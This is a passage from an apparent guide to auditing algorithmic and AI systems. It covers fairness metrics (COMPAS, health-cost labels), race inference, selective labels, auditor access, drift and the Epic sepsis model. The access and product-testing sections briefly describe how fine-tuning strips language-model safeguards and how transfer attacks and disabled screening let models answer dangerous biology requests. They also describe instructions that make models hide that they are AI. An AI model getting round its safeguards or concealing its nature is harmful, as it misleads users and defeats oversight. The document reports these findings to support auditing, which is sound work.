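ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased after finding that, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the difference in base rates, and argued that the score is equally accurate for both groups. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe's case rests on predictive parity, which means that flags are about equally reliable in each group, as in the last row of the table.

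ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures are consistent with each other. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe measured how many of the flagged people reoffended. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates (51% and 39%), a score whose flags are equally reliable for both groups must have some gap in its error rates.

The difference in base rates explains only part of this gap in false positives, however, so it is only a partial defence of COMPAS. The tool also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did. If it had flagged 52% in both groups, with flags as reliable as before, the identity gives a false positive rate of about 33% for Black defendants. That is still well above the 23% for white defendants, but it isn't nearly double.

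Chouldechova also shows that if everyone rated high-risk gets the same extra penalty, the average extra penalty for Black and white defendants who don't reoffend differs by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating meant 30 more days in jail, the difference would be 30 × 0.214, or about 6.4 days.

A score that is calibrated by race can still be miscalibrated by sex. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A judge who read the rating the same way for everyone would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but ProPublica reports that Broward County wasn't using it.

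### A calibrated score for the wrong outcome

All these measures assume that the outcome label is a good proxy for what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can go wrong when it isn't. The study examined a commercial program that US health systems use to score patients and find those who need extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for a decision.

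The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked calibration by race would have passed the program.

But the hospital wanted to find sick patients, not expensive ones. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because health systems spend about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes such as poorer access to transport, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Leaving race out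 of the program's inputs did not prevent the problem.

To estimate its effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from a swap that used patients' actual illnesses, which no program would know in advance, so it does not show the result of training the program on a better label. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% for a model that predicted costs and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions. The second model is less suited to saving money, because the patients it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for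 the first. Doctors' judgment made little difference, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

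Multicalibration would not have helped here, because a program that predicted costs accurately for every subgroup would have reproduced the unequal spending in finer detail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method addresses bias that arises while a program learns from data, not bias already in the data.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, write that no basic check will reveal this kind of error, which they have found to be more common than poor accuracy for one group. They advise auditors to ask what decision the score supports, state what an ideal score would predict for that purpose, and compare it with what the system predicts. The auditor can then look for a separate measure of the ideal outcome and test whether people with the same score have the same needs. An auditor should ask the lender the same question. If the lender wants to know who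 can afford a loan, recorded defaults are only a stand-in, and they depend on how patient each branch is with late payers. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, add that an audit should name the stand-ins a system uses and the alternatives its owners considered.

### Responses to the conflict

When the label is sound and the measures still disagree, the auditor can choose the main measure based on which error does more harm, as in any group comparison. A wrong flag from COMPAS can keep someone in jail, whereas the hospital's program does harm when it misses a sick patient.

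Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer strengthening calibration to forcing error rates to match. They imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were calibrated. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's eight were given 20%. Nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, so a gap like this is not in itself a sign of discrimination. This is a good argument about how to judge the forecaster but a weaker one about what a court should do with a forecast, because a defendant held before trial may lose a job, while a mistaken forecast of rain does not harm a sunny day.

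The court or lender can also keep the score and change the decision. Setting a higher threshold for one group can equalize a chosen error rate, but two people with the same calibrated score then get different treatment, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Making the consequence of a flag milder avoids that problem. If a flag added 5 days in jail instead of 30, the average difference between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend would fall from 6.4 days to about 1. Similarly, the lender could have an officer ask flagged applicants for more documents instead of refusing them.

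Better predictors help too. In the worked example, raising PPV from 0.8 to 0.95 in both groups would cut the false positive rates from 15% and 3.75% to about 3.2% and 0.8%. One rate would still be four times the other, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. But the information needed to improve the predictions may be expensive or intrusive to collect, and for some outcomes it may not exist.

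Finally, the base rates may be wrong. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one and half in the other. The recorded base rates would be 30% and 20%, and a score calibrated to arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, on average, than people in the second. This problem weakens both sides' evidence in the COMPAS dispute, because the calibration results and the error rates depend on the same arrests. The records can also contain simpler mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important one in the two-year data, which many later studies of fairness have used.

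### What to report when measures disagree

An auditor should not call such a system "fair" or "biased" without naming the measure. The report should give each group's size, base rate, positive predictive value and error rates at the threshold in use, and its calibration at each level of the score, all with intervals. It should also describe what the outcome label records and what it was meant to stand for, and identify the main measure and the harm it captures.

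The identity can help the auditor work out how much of a gap comes from the base rates. The lender's system wrongly flagged 6% of creditworthy borrowers in Group A and 23.3% in Group B. If, as supposed earlier, it missed 23 of the 70 defaulters in Group A and 7 of the 30 in Group B, then the base rates were 8.5% and 16.7%, and 51% of the flags in Group A were correct but only 40% in Group B. Starting with Group A and changing one factor at a time gives:

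| | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Group A | 6.0% |
| With Group B's base rate | 12.9% |
| And Group B's true positive rate | 14.7% |
| And Group B's PPV (the actual Group B) | 23.3% |

About 7 of the 17 points come from the difference in base rates, and about 9 from flags that were less reliable in Group B. The exact split depends on the order of the steps. Base rates do not explain those 9 points, so the lender should find out whether its model lacks information that would separate good risks from bad ones in Group B. But the system made only 150 flags, and the 95% interval for the difference in PPV runs from about −5 to +28 points, so the auditor should ask for more cases before telling the lender that its flags are less reliable for one group.

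## Missing data about the people a system affects

The auditor can't learn anything about Group B from more cases if the lender's records don't show who belongs to it, or what would have happened to the applicants the lender refused. Records about people often have such gaps, some of which make a system look better than it is and others worse.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

US lenders must not discriminate by race, but outside mortgage lending the law generally bars them from asking applicants what race they are. Regulators and companies therefore often infer it. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

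P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 30% are white and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.020% of the country's Black residents, 0.005% of its white residents and 0.010% of everyone else:

| | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Probability |
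|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 0.020% | 0.0120% | 83% |
| White | 30% | 0.005% | 0.0015% | 10% |
| Other | 10% | 0.010% | 0.0010% | 7% |

The address has raised the probability that the applicant is Black from 60% to 83%.

The formula assumes that, within a group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which isn't quite true. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out. The probabilities are still fairly accurate on the whole, but even accurate probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate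 of the gap between groups.

### How inference can inflate or hide a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses two invented neighbourhoods to show how guessing people's group from their address can exaggerate a disparity. The richer neighbourhood has 70 residents from Group A and 30 from Group B, and the poorer one has 30 and 70. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. It therefore approves 70% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the addresses might assign all the residents of each neighbourhood to its larger group, and would then measure a gap of 100 points.

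The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each resident of the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in Group A and 0.3 of a person in Group B. Here that gives the correct 40 points. But suppose a second lender ignores neighbourhoods and approves 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B in both. The true gap is again 40 points, and now weighting nearly hides it:

| | True gap | Assign to likeliest group | Weight by probability | Fit a straight line |
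|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender (decides by neighbourhood) | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Second lender (decides by group) | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |

For the last column, the auditor plots approval rates against the probability of belonging to Group A and extends the line to 0% and 100%. This gives an impossible result for the first lender but the correct one for the second. Weighting works when group makes no difference among people with the same name and address, while the line works when name and address make no difference among people in the same group. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that the true gap lies between the two estimates if both differences run in the same direction. An auditor can therefore report a range, but needs some evidence about the direction, such as a small sample of people who have stated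 their race.

Using inferred race can make a measured gap too large or too small. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when registering, to average car insurance premiums for their area, age and sex. They then inferred the voters' race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. For Asian voters, the gap was $2.04 by stated race and $1.77 by inferred race. The method labelled about a third of the Black voters as white.

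McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found a much larger error, also with North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap of 24.1 points. Their correction gave a gap of 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people who share a race, area and other recorded traits, so it would be unsafe to use when auditing a lender whose staff react to applicants' names.

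These errors matter because regulators have acted on such estimates. According to Chen and colleagues, regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a US auto lender, and the case was controversial partly because other studies had found that the method overstated gaps.

### Asking people, and protecting their answers

Auditors can instead ask people directly, but many don't answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who work there. In that group, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. BISG estimates for a random sample of all US members were 23.3% and 21.9%. The two gaps are similar, but the people who answered seem to hold senior roles far more often than the rest. A survey of a few thousand randomly chosen people, with reminders to those who don't reply,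 would usually provide better evidence than answers from a much larger number of volunteers. Auditors could also use it to measure how often the inferences are wrong.

LinkedIn has built a way to combine race estimates with data about its products without letting either team see the other's records. It relies on two kinds of encryption:

1. Both teams encrypt every member's identity number, one after the other. The order makes no difference to the result, so the teams can match their files without revealing who is in them.
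2. The product team encrypts its results in a form that still allows addition. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products.
3. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The system can process two files of 20 million records each in under an hour. For the seniority figures, the researchers skipped the encrypted addition to make the numbers easier to compare. Encryption protects the members but does not correct errors in BISG, which also affect the totals.

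A company can also give the sensitive step to a trusted third party. Airbnb, the home rental company, has an outside partner estimate the race that others would perceive from a guest's first name and profile photo. The partner's estimates let Airbnb compare how often guests' attempts to book succeed. Its first results came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares two years:

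| | Perceived as Black | Perceived as white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, 2021 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 points |
| Successful, 2023 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 1.4 points |

Perceived race suits this purpose because a host who discriminates also sees only a name and a photo. The gap between Black and white guests' failure rates nearly halved in percentage points from 2021 to 2023, but the rate for Black guests was still 37% higher in 2023, compared with 46% higher in 2021. Some of the improvement may have come from Airbnb letting more guests book without a host's approval, rather than from changes in hosts' decisions.

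### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. To measure error rates by ethnicity, a company needs data that the law discourages it from holding. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems, so the lender can rely on it whether it built its model or bought it. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six conditions:

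- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
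- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The article bans access by other parties but doesn't say whether an outside auditor counts as one. On a cautious reading, the company would run the calculation itself, using code the auditor had checked, and hand over only totals. Once the data is deleted, a new auditor can't repeat the test a year later, so the company should keep the code and the counts for each group, provided the counts are too large to identify anyone.

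The lender can test for gaps by age or sex under the ordinary data protection rules, because neither is a special category of data. Ethnicity inferred from surnames is still information about a person's ethnic origin, so inferring it may not avoid the restrictions.

The regulation's preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to an existing exception in data protection law. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary and keep its scope narrow, the National Law Review reports. Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems used in hiring and credit don't apply until December 2, 2027. Until then, a company worried about data protection may find it easier not to test. Data protection law may also change, since EU member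 states agreed on their position on a separate reform in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles from the German news site netzpolitik.org.

### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail decisions, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Hiring, medical testing and child welfare have the same problem.

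Suppose 1,000 people applied for loans before the lender had an AI system, and loan officers approved 600 of them. The auditor now tests a new model, which gives every applicant a default risk of either 10% or 40%. The last column shows what nobody in reality would know:

| Score | Approved | Defaulted | Refused | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 180 |

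With a threshold of 30%, the system flags everyone who scores 40%. Its results look quite different once the refused applicants are included:

| | Approved applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate at a score of 10% | 10% | 11.7% |
| Default rate at a score of 40% | 40% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 24.1% |

The score looks perfectly calibrated on approved applicants because the officers used information the model lacks, perhaps from interviews, to pick the safer people at each score. If they had chosen at random among people with the same score, calibration measured on approved applicants would have matched calibration for all applicants. The error rates would still have been wrong, because officers approved five-sixths of the low scorers and only a quarter of the high scorers.

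Unequal treatment in the past can even make a group look safer than it is. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) describes a hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a stricter standard. Those hired are unusually productive, so a model trained on them overestimates the productivity of African American applicants in general. Similarly, if the loan officers were stricter with Group B, its approved borrowers would default less often than other people in Group B with the same scores.

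Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from approved applicants, a practice called reject inference. If the auditor assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same score, the estimated false positive rate is 30.8%. That is closer to the true 25.4% than the 11.8% in the records, but it is too high because the refused applicants were riskier than assumed.

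Approving some refused applicants at random provides direct evidence of whether they would repay. If the lender approves 30 of the 300 high scorers it would have refused, about 18 will default. The 95% interval for the default rate is still wide, roughly 42% to 78%. At $6,000 each, the defaults cost the lender $108,000 before any interest it earns from the other 12 borrowers. People who can't repay suffer too, so the lender should use small loans and exclude anyone a loan would clearly harm. The results then don't apply to the people it excluded. A court could not use this method to release defendants it believed to be dangerous.

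Differences between officers can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose the lender assigns applications to two officers at random, 1,000 each. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 90 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 170 default. The extra 200 approvals account for 80 defaults, so the default rate among people whom only the lenient officer would approve is about 40%. This works only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. It also provides no information about the 200 people in each batch whom even the lenient officer would refuse.

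Without such evidence, an auditor can still calculate bounds. If the auditor assumes nothing about which of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 9.8% to 44.4%. If refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as approved ones with the same score, but no more than twice as often, the range narrows to between 18.2% and 31.2%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The auditor should state the assumption next to the narrower range, because a reader who rejects it can rely only on the wider range.

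### People who never enter the records

An auditor can't find people who left no record by sampling recorded applicants, just as an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by confirming recorded receivables. Suppose 100 disabled people and 1,000 others start a timed online test for a job. The test doesn't work with some screen readers, so only 60 of the disabled applicants finish, compared with 950 of the others. Half of each group's finishers pass. If the employer's records contain only completed tests, the impact ratio is 1.00. Among everyone who started the test, the pass rates are 30% for disabled applicants and 47.5% for the others, so the ratio is 0.63.

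The auditor should therefore ask for counts at every stage, including people who opened the application, started it, asked for an adjustment or gave up. Disabled testers can also try to complete the application with their own equipment. People who never apply are harder to find. If a district has 20% of a city's small businesses but only 5% of the loan applications come from there, the lender may have discouraged residents, or they may prefer another bank. The counts don't show which explanation is right, so someone has to ask the residents.

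A system can also affect people who never use it. If the lender refuses a shop owner a loan, the shop's employees may lose their jobs. If it approves a loan the owner can't repay, a relative who guaranteed the loan may have to pay. The auditor can find such people by tracing what happens after each decision and asking who gains or loses.

Complaints helped to reveal a problem at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. DUO used risk profiles and staff judgment to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Journalists approached 70 lawyers who had defended students accused of this, and 32 shared information. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), those 32 lawyers said 367 of their 376 court cases involved students with a migrant background.

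The 98% figure covered only students who went to court and relied on lawyers' accounts of their clients' backgrounds. It did not measure bias in DUO's system, but it was a very good reason to investigate. The accounting firm PwC later confirmed the pattern, and the government apologised. Earlier work had relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands, which already held records of people's origins, then supplied better data on students' origins to the research organization Algorithm Audit. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more inspection visits than others even when their risk of fraud was low.

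As with New York's hiring law, a lack of complaints would not have shown that DUO's system was fair. Auditors should also find people to interview through legal aid offices, unions, disability groups and translators, and ask them where they gave up and what they lost as a result. Affected communities should take part before the tests begin, while they can still influence which groups and harms the auditor examines. In Singapore's red teaming exercise, Indian participants added caste to the list of concerns to test. The auditor should pay participants for their time and report which of their concerns the tests left out, because a company could otherwise present a single meeting as the community's approval.

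People who attend such meetings may be unusually angry, well organized or confident, so their accounts can't show how common a problem is. But those accounts can help the auditor decide what to measure, as the lawyers' accounts did in the DUO case.

### Groups too small to measure

Some groups are too small to test reliably even with perfect records. If the lender receives 20,000 applications a year and a group makes up 0.5% of them, that is 100 people, about a quarter of the 385 needed for a reasonably precise error rate.

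Pooling four years would provide 400. But if the group's false positive rate was 20% for two years and 5% for the two years after an update, the pooled rate of 12.5% describes neither version. Running the current model on all four years of applications avoids that problem, though the applicants themselves may have changed. Pooling also requires the lender to keep sensitive data for years, which conflicts with Article 4a's deletion rule.

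Statistical borrowing combines a small group's results with those of related groups. If the system wrongly flags 6 of 20 people, the group's own rate is 30%. If related groups average 10%, and the statistical model gives that average as much weight as 40 people, the estimate becomes (6 + 4) ÷ (20 + 40), or about 17%. An auditor should publish both figures, since the lower one could hide unequal treatment. The method requires no extra people from the small group, so it usually carries the least privacy risk, but the lender still needs to know which group each person belongs to.

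Targeted collection, in which the auditor recruits more people from the group, gives the most direct evidence but can also pose the greatest privacy risk. In a small community, an age, an occupation and a postcode may be enough to identify someone, and researchers may keep returning to the same few hundred people. Testing a chatbot in a less-used language is easier, because the auditor can pay speakers to write realistic questions and grade the answers without collecting any customer's data. For the lender's chatbot, this would be better than waiting years for enough real conversations.

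Privacy protections can make small groups harder to measure. Before using members' stated race, LinkedIn's system randomly changes about 5% of the answers to one of the other five categories, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. If a group makes up 0.5% of those who answered, about two-thirds of the people recorded in it after this step would belong to other groups. An auditor who knows the probabilities can correct for this on average, but the corrected figure is much less precise. Badrinarayanan and colleagues list the correction as future work.

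## Testing a system that is in use and keeps changing

Auditors lack some data because the companies that hold it won't share it. Even an auditor who gets all the data is testing a system that may change before anyone reads the report.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor may be able to query the system from outside, read logs of its decisions and their outcomes, inspect the inside of the model, or question staff and read internal records. The three tests need different kinds of access:

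| Access | Demographic performance | Adversarial testing | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Paired inputs, or error rates on labelled cases the auditor brings | Attacks an outsider could make | Only if the system shows its confidence and the auditor knows the right answers |
| Logs and outcomes | Selection and error rates for real people, if the auditor knows their groups | Traces of past attacks, but no new ones | The full test, on cases with known outcomes |
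| Model internals | Clues to the cause of a gap | Stronger attacks, and retraining to remove safeguards | Raw scores or token probabilities that the product hides |
| Staff and records | How the company made its labels and whom its data leave out | Weaknesses the company already knows about | What the score was meant to predict, and when anyone last adjusted it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors must at least be able to query a system, because this provides concrete evidence about that particular system. An auditor can run the same queries on any model, however it works, and can test situations that have not yet come up in use.

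*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. A system may accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, they can't be certain from any finite number of queries how the system will behave on the rest. Testers who can only query the system also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it.

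A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which change to an input will have the most effect. In the lender's toy model, the weight on the debt share gives this effect directly, so anyone who can read it can work out how much debt an applicant has to hide to fall below the threshold. Someone without the weights would have to find that amount by trial and error. For a neural network, software calculates the same kind of quantity, called a gradient, for every part of the input.

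Testers with full access can also retrain a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into language models. This matters if the weights could leak or if customers can retrain the model. Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access by developing an attack on a model whose weights are public and trying it on a closed one. This method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

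Most of these advantages concern attacks. The weights would barely help an auditor measure the false positive rate in Group B, or find out whether 12% of borrowers who score 0.12 default. The auditor needs the lender's logs for that, joined to records of which borrowers later defaulted. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment would gain much more from an auditor with the logs than from one with the weights.

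A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence about groups that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to please liberal or conservative users. If a program that reads the model's internal state can't detect which kind of user is present, that is stronger evidence against such pandering than a list of neutral answers. These programs are still imperfect, though, and a better one might detect what the first missed.

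Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. That is an exaggeration for tests that rely on counting, but someone still has to explain the records being counted. A code in the lender's log might mean "repaid early" at one branch and "written off" at another, and perhaps only an employee would know.

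Long contact with staff can also make auditors less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this would probably lead to "cultural capture." Chiodo also expects auditors who befriend the staff to find it harder to criticize the company.

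### Security and privacy objections

Companies object that auditors could leak a model's weights or other trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use the weights without taking a copy. They could run calculations through a remote interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Or they could develop their tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. Neither method fully solves the problem, since some permitted calculations might reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, and somebody would have to rule on disputed requests.

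Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential records under contracts and professional rules that punish disclosure. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

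Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should keep the company from watching the tests, so it can't tune its system to them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in production.

Privacy is the harder objection to sharing logs, because they describe customers who never agreed to an audit. The company could run the auditor's code itself and release only totals, as with ethnicity data under the EU's rules. The auditor would then need to check that the code ran on all the records, for example by comparing the number of loans in the results with the number in the audited accounts.

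Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without a good reason. At a minimum, the report should state what access the auditor had. "We found no way to extract customer data" is much weaker evidence after a week of outside queries than after a month of access to the model's weights.

### Testing the model is not testing the product

Customers use a product, and the model is only one part of it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) compares variants of the same saved model with different safeguards. With the separate screening programs switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test of dangerous biology. Every variant with the product's full safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported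 the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

An auditor who tested only the product would not have learned how heavily it relied on the outer layer of protection. Testing only the early model would have led the auditor to conclude wrongly that the product would answer those requests.

A company's standing instructions to a model can matter just as much. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI. When users asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. A single instruction to suppress disclosure reduced the rate to below 30% even for the best models. A bank that chose a model for its honesty on this test could therefore lose that benefit by adding such an instruction.

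The wording of users' questions explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. Testers who write all their questions in one style can therefore get a misleading result even when they test the right product.

Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, can also introduce errors. If the lender's chatbot retrieves last year's loan terms, even a good model will quote the wrong interest rate.

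Human reviewers change the result again. Suppose the software's error rates for Groups A and B stay the same for new applicants, and loan officers clear 60% of the wrongly flagged applicants in Group A but only 20% in Group B:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the software | 6.0% | 23.3% | 3.9 |
| Wrongly refused after review | 2.4% | 18.7% | 7.8 |

The officers have helped both groups, but the ratio between the groups' error rates has doubled. An auditor who tested only the software would miss the increase.

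Responsibility for these parts is often split. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an auditor may need access to several organizations, because a company that deploys an AI application may rely on another developer's model. In the lender's case, the developer has the weights and training data, while the lender has the threshold, the officers and the repayment records, so neither can supply all the evidence alone. The lender should therefore secure audit rights in its contract with the developer before it needs them. The auditor should also record who controls each part, so that someone is responsible for fixing any problems the tests find.

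### Three kinds of drift

A system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This is called drift, and it can come from changes in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them.

Inputs drift when different people start using the system. Suppose that among Group B's creditworthy borrowers, the model wrongly flags 10% of employees and 40% of self-employed people. If the self-employed share of these borrowers rises from 30% to 60%, the group's false positive rate rises from 19% to 28%, even though the rates for employees and self-employed people stay the same.

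Calibration can also worsen when the mix of people being scored changes. In the district where half the borrowers had a 5% risk and half a 35% risk, a score of 20% for everyone was calibrated. If the riskier borrowers come to make up four-fifths of the total, 29% will default and the score will be too low. An adversarial test can go out of date if a chatbot that was safe in English starts to receive questions in a language that nobody tested.

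Outcomes drift when the base rate changes. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 10% to 15%, but borrowers who default and borrowers who repay each look the same on paper as before. The system's two error rates won't change. Its scores, however, will now be too low:

new odds of default = old odds × (0.15/0.85) ÷ (0.10/0.90)

Borrowers who score 0.12 will default about 18% of the time. If the recession affects only Group B, the scores will become miscalibrated for that group alone. An auditor who tracked only the gaps in error rates would not detect this miscalibration.

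A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is usually the most damaging. After a sharp rise in interest rates, spending half of one's income on debts may be much riskier than it was when the model was trained. The risk scores of heavily indebted borrowers will then be too low, and the system will miss more defaults. If more people in Group B have variable-rate debts, the gap in false negative rates will widen.

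Attackers can cause this kind of drift deliberately. Once brokers teach applicants to move debts temporarily to relatives, a low reported debt becomes weaker evidence that the applicant will repay. A system can also become easier to attack while it and its ordinary users stay the same, because attackers learn and share what works.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model's results can be very different outside its developer's own tests, as they were for a hospital system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

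Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and calibration was poor. At an alert threshold of 6, the published figures give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
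|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. It usefully flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly, but it flagged about 38 patients in total for each of those 183.

The study covered a single health system, and Epic later revised the model. Michigan's patients or its definition of sepsis may have differed from those in Epic's tests, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the model's performance drifted over time. For a hospital deciding whether to trust the alerts, how well the model performs at its own site matters more than the cause of any shortfall.

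The 2026 study of pymetrics, a vendor of hiring games, found a similar problem across employers. Some positions had adverse impact despite the vendor's earlier efforts to remove bias. An employer or hospital that relies on a vendor's average assumes that its site is typical.

### Monitoring between audits

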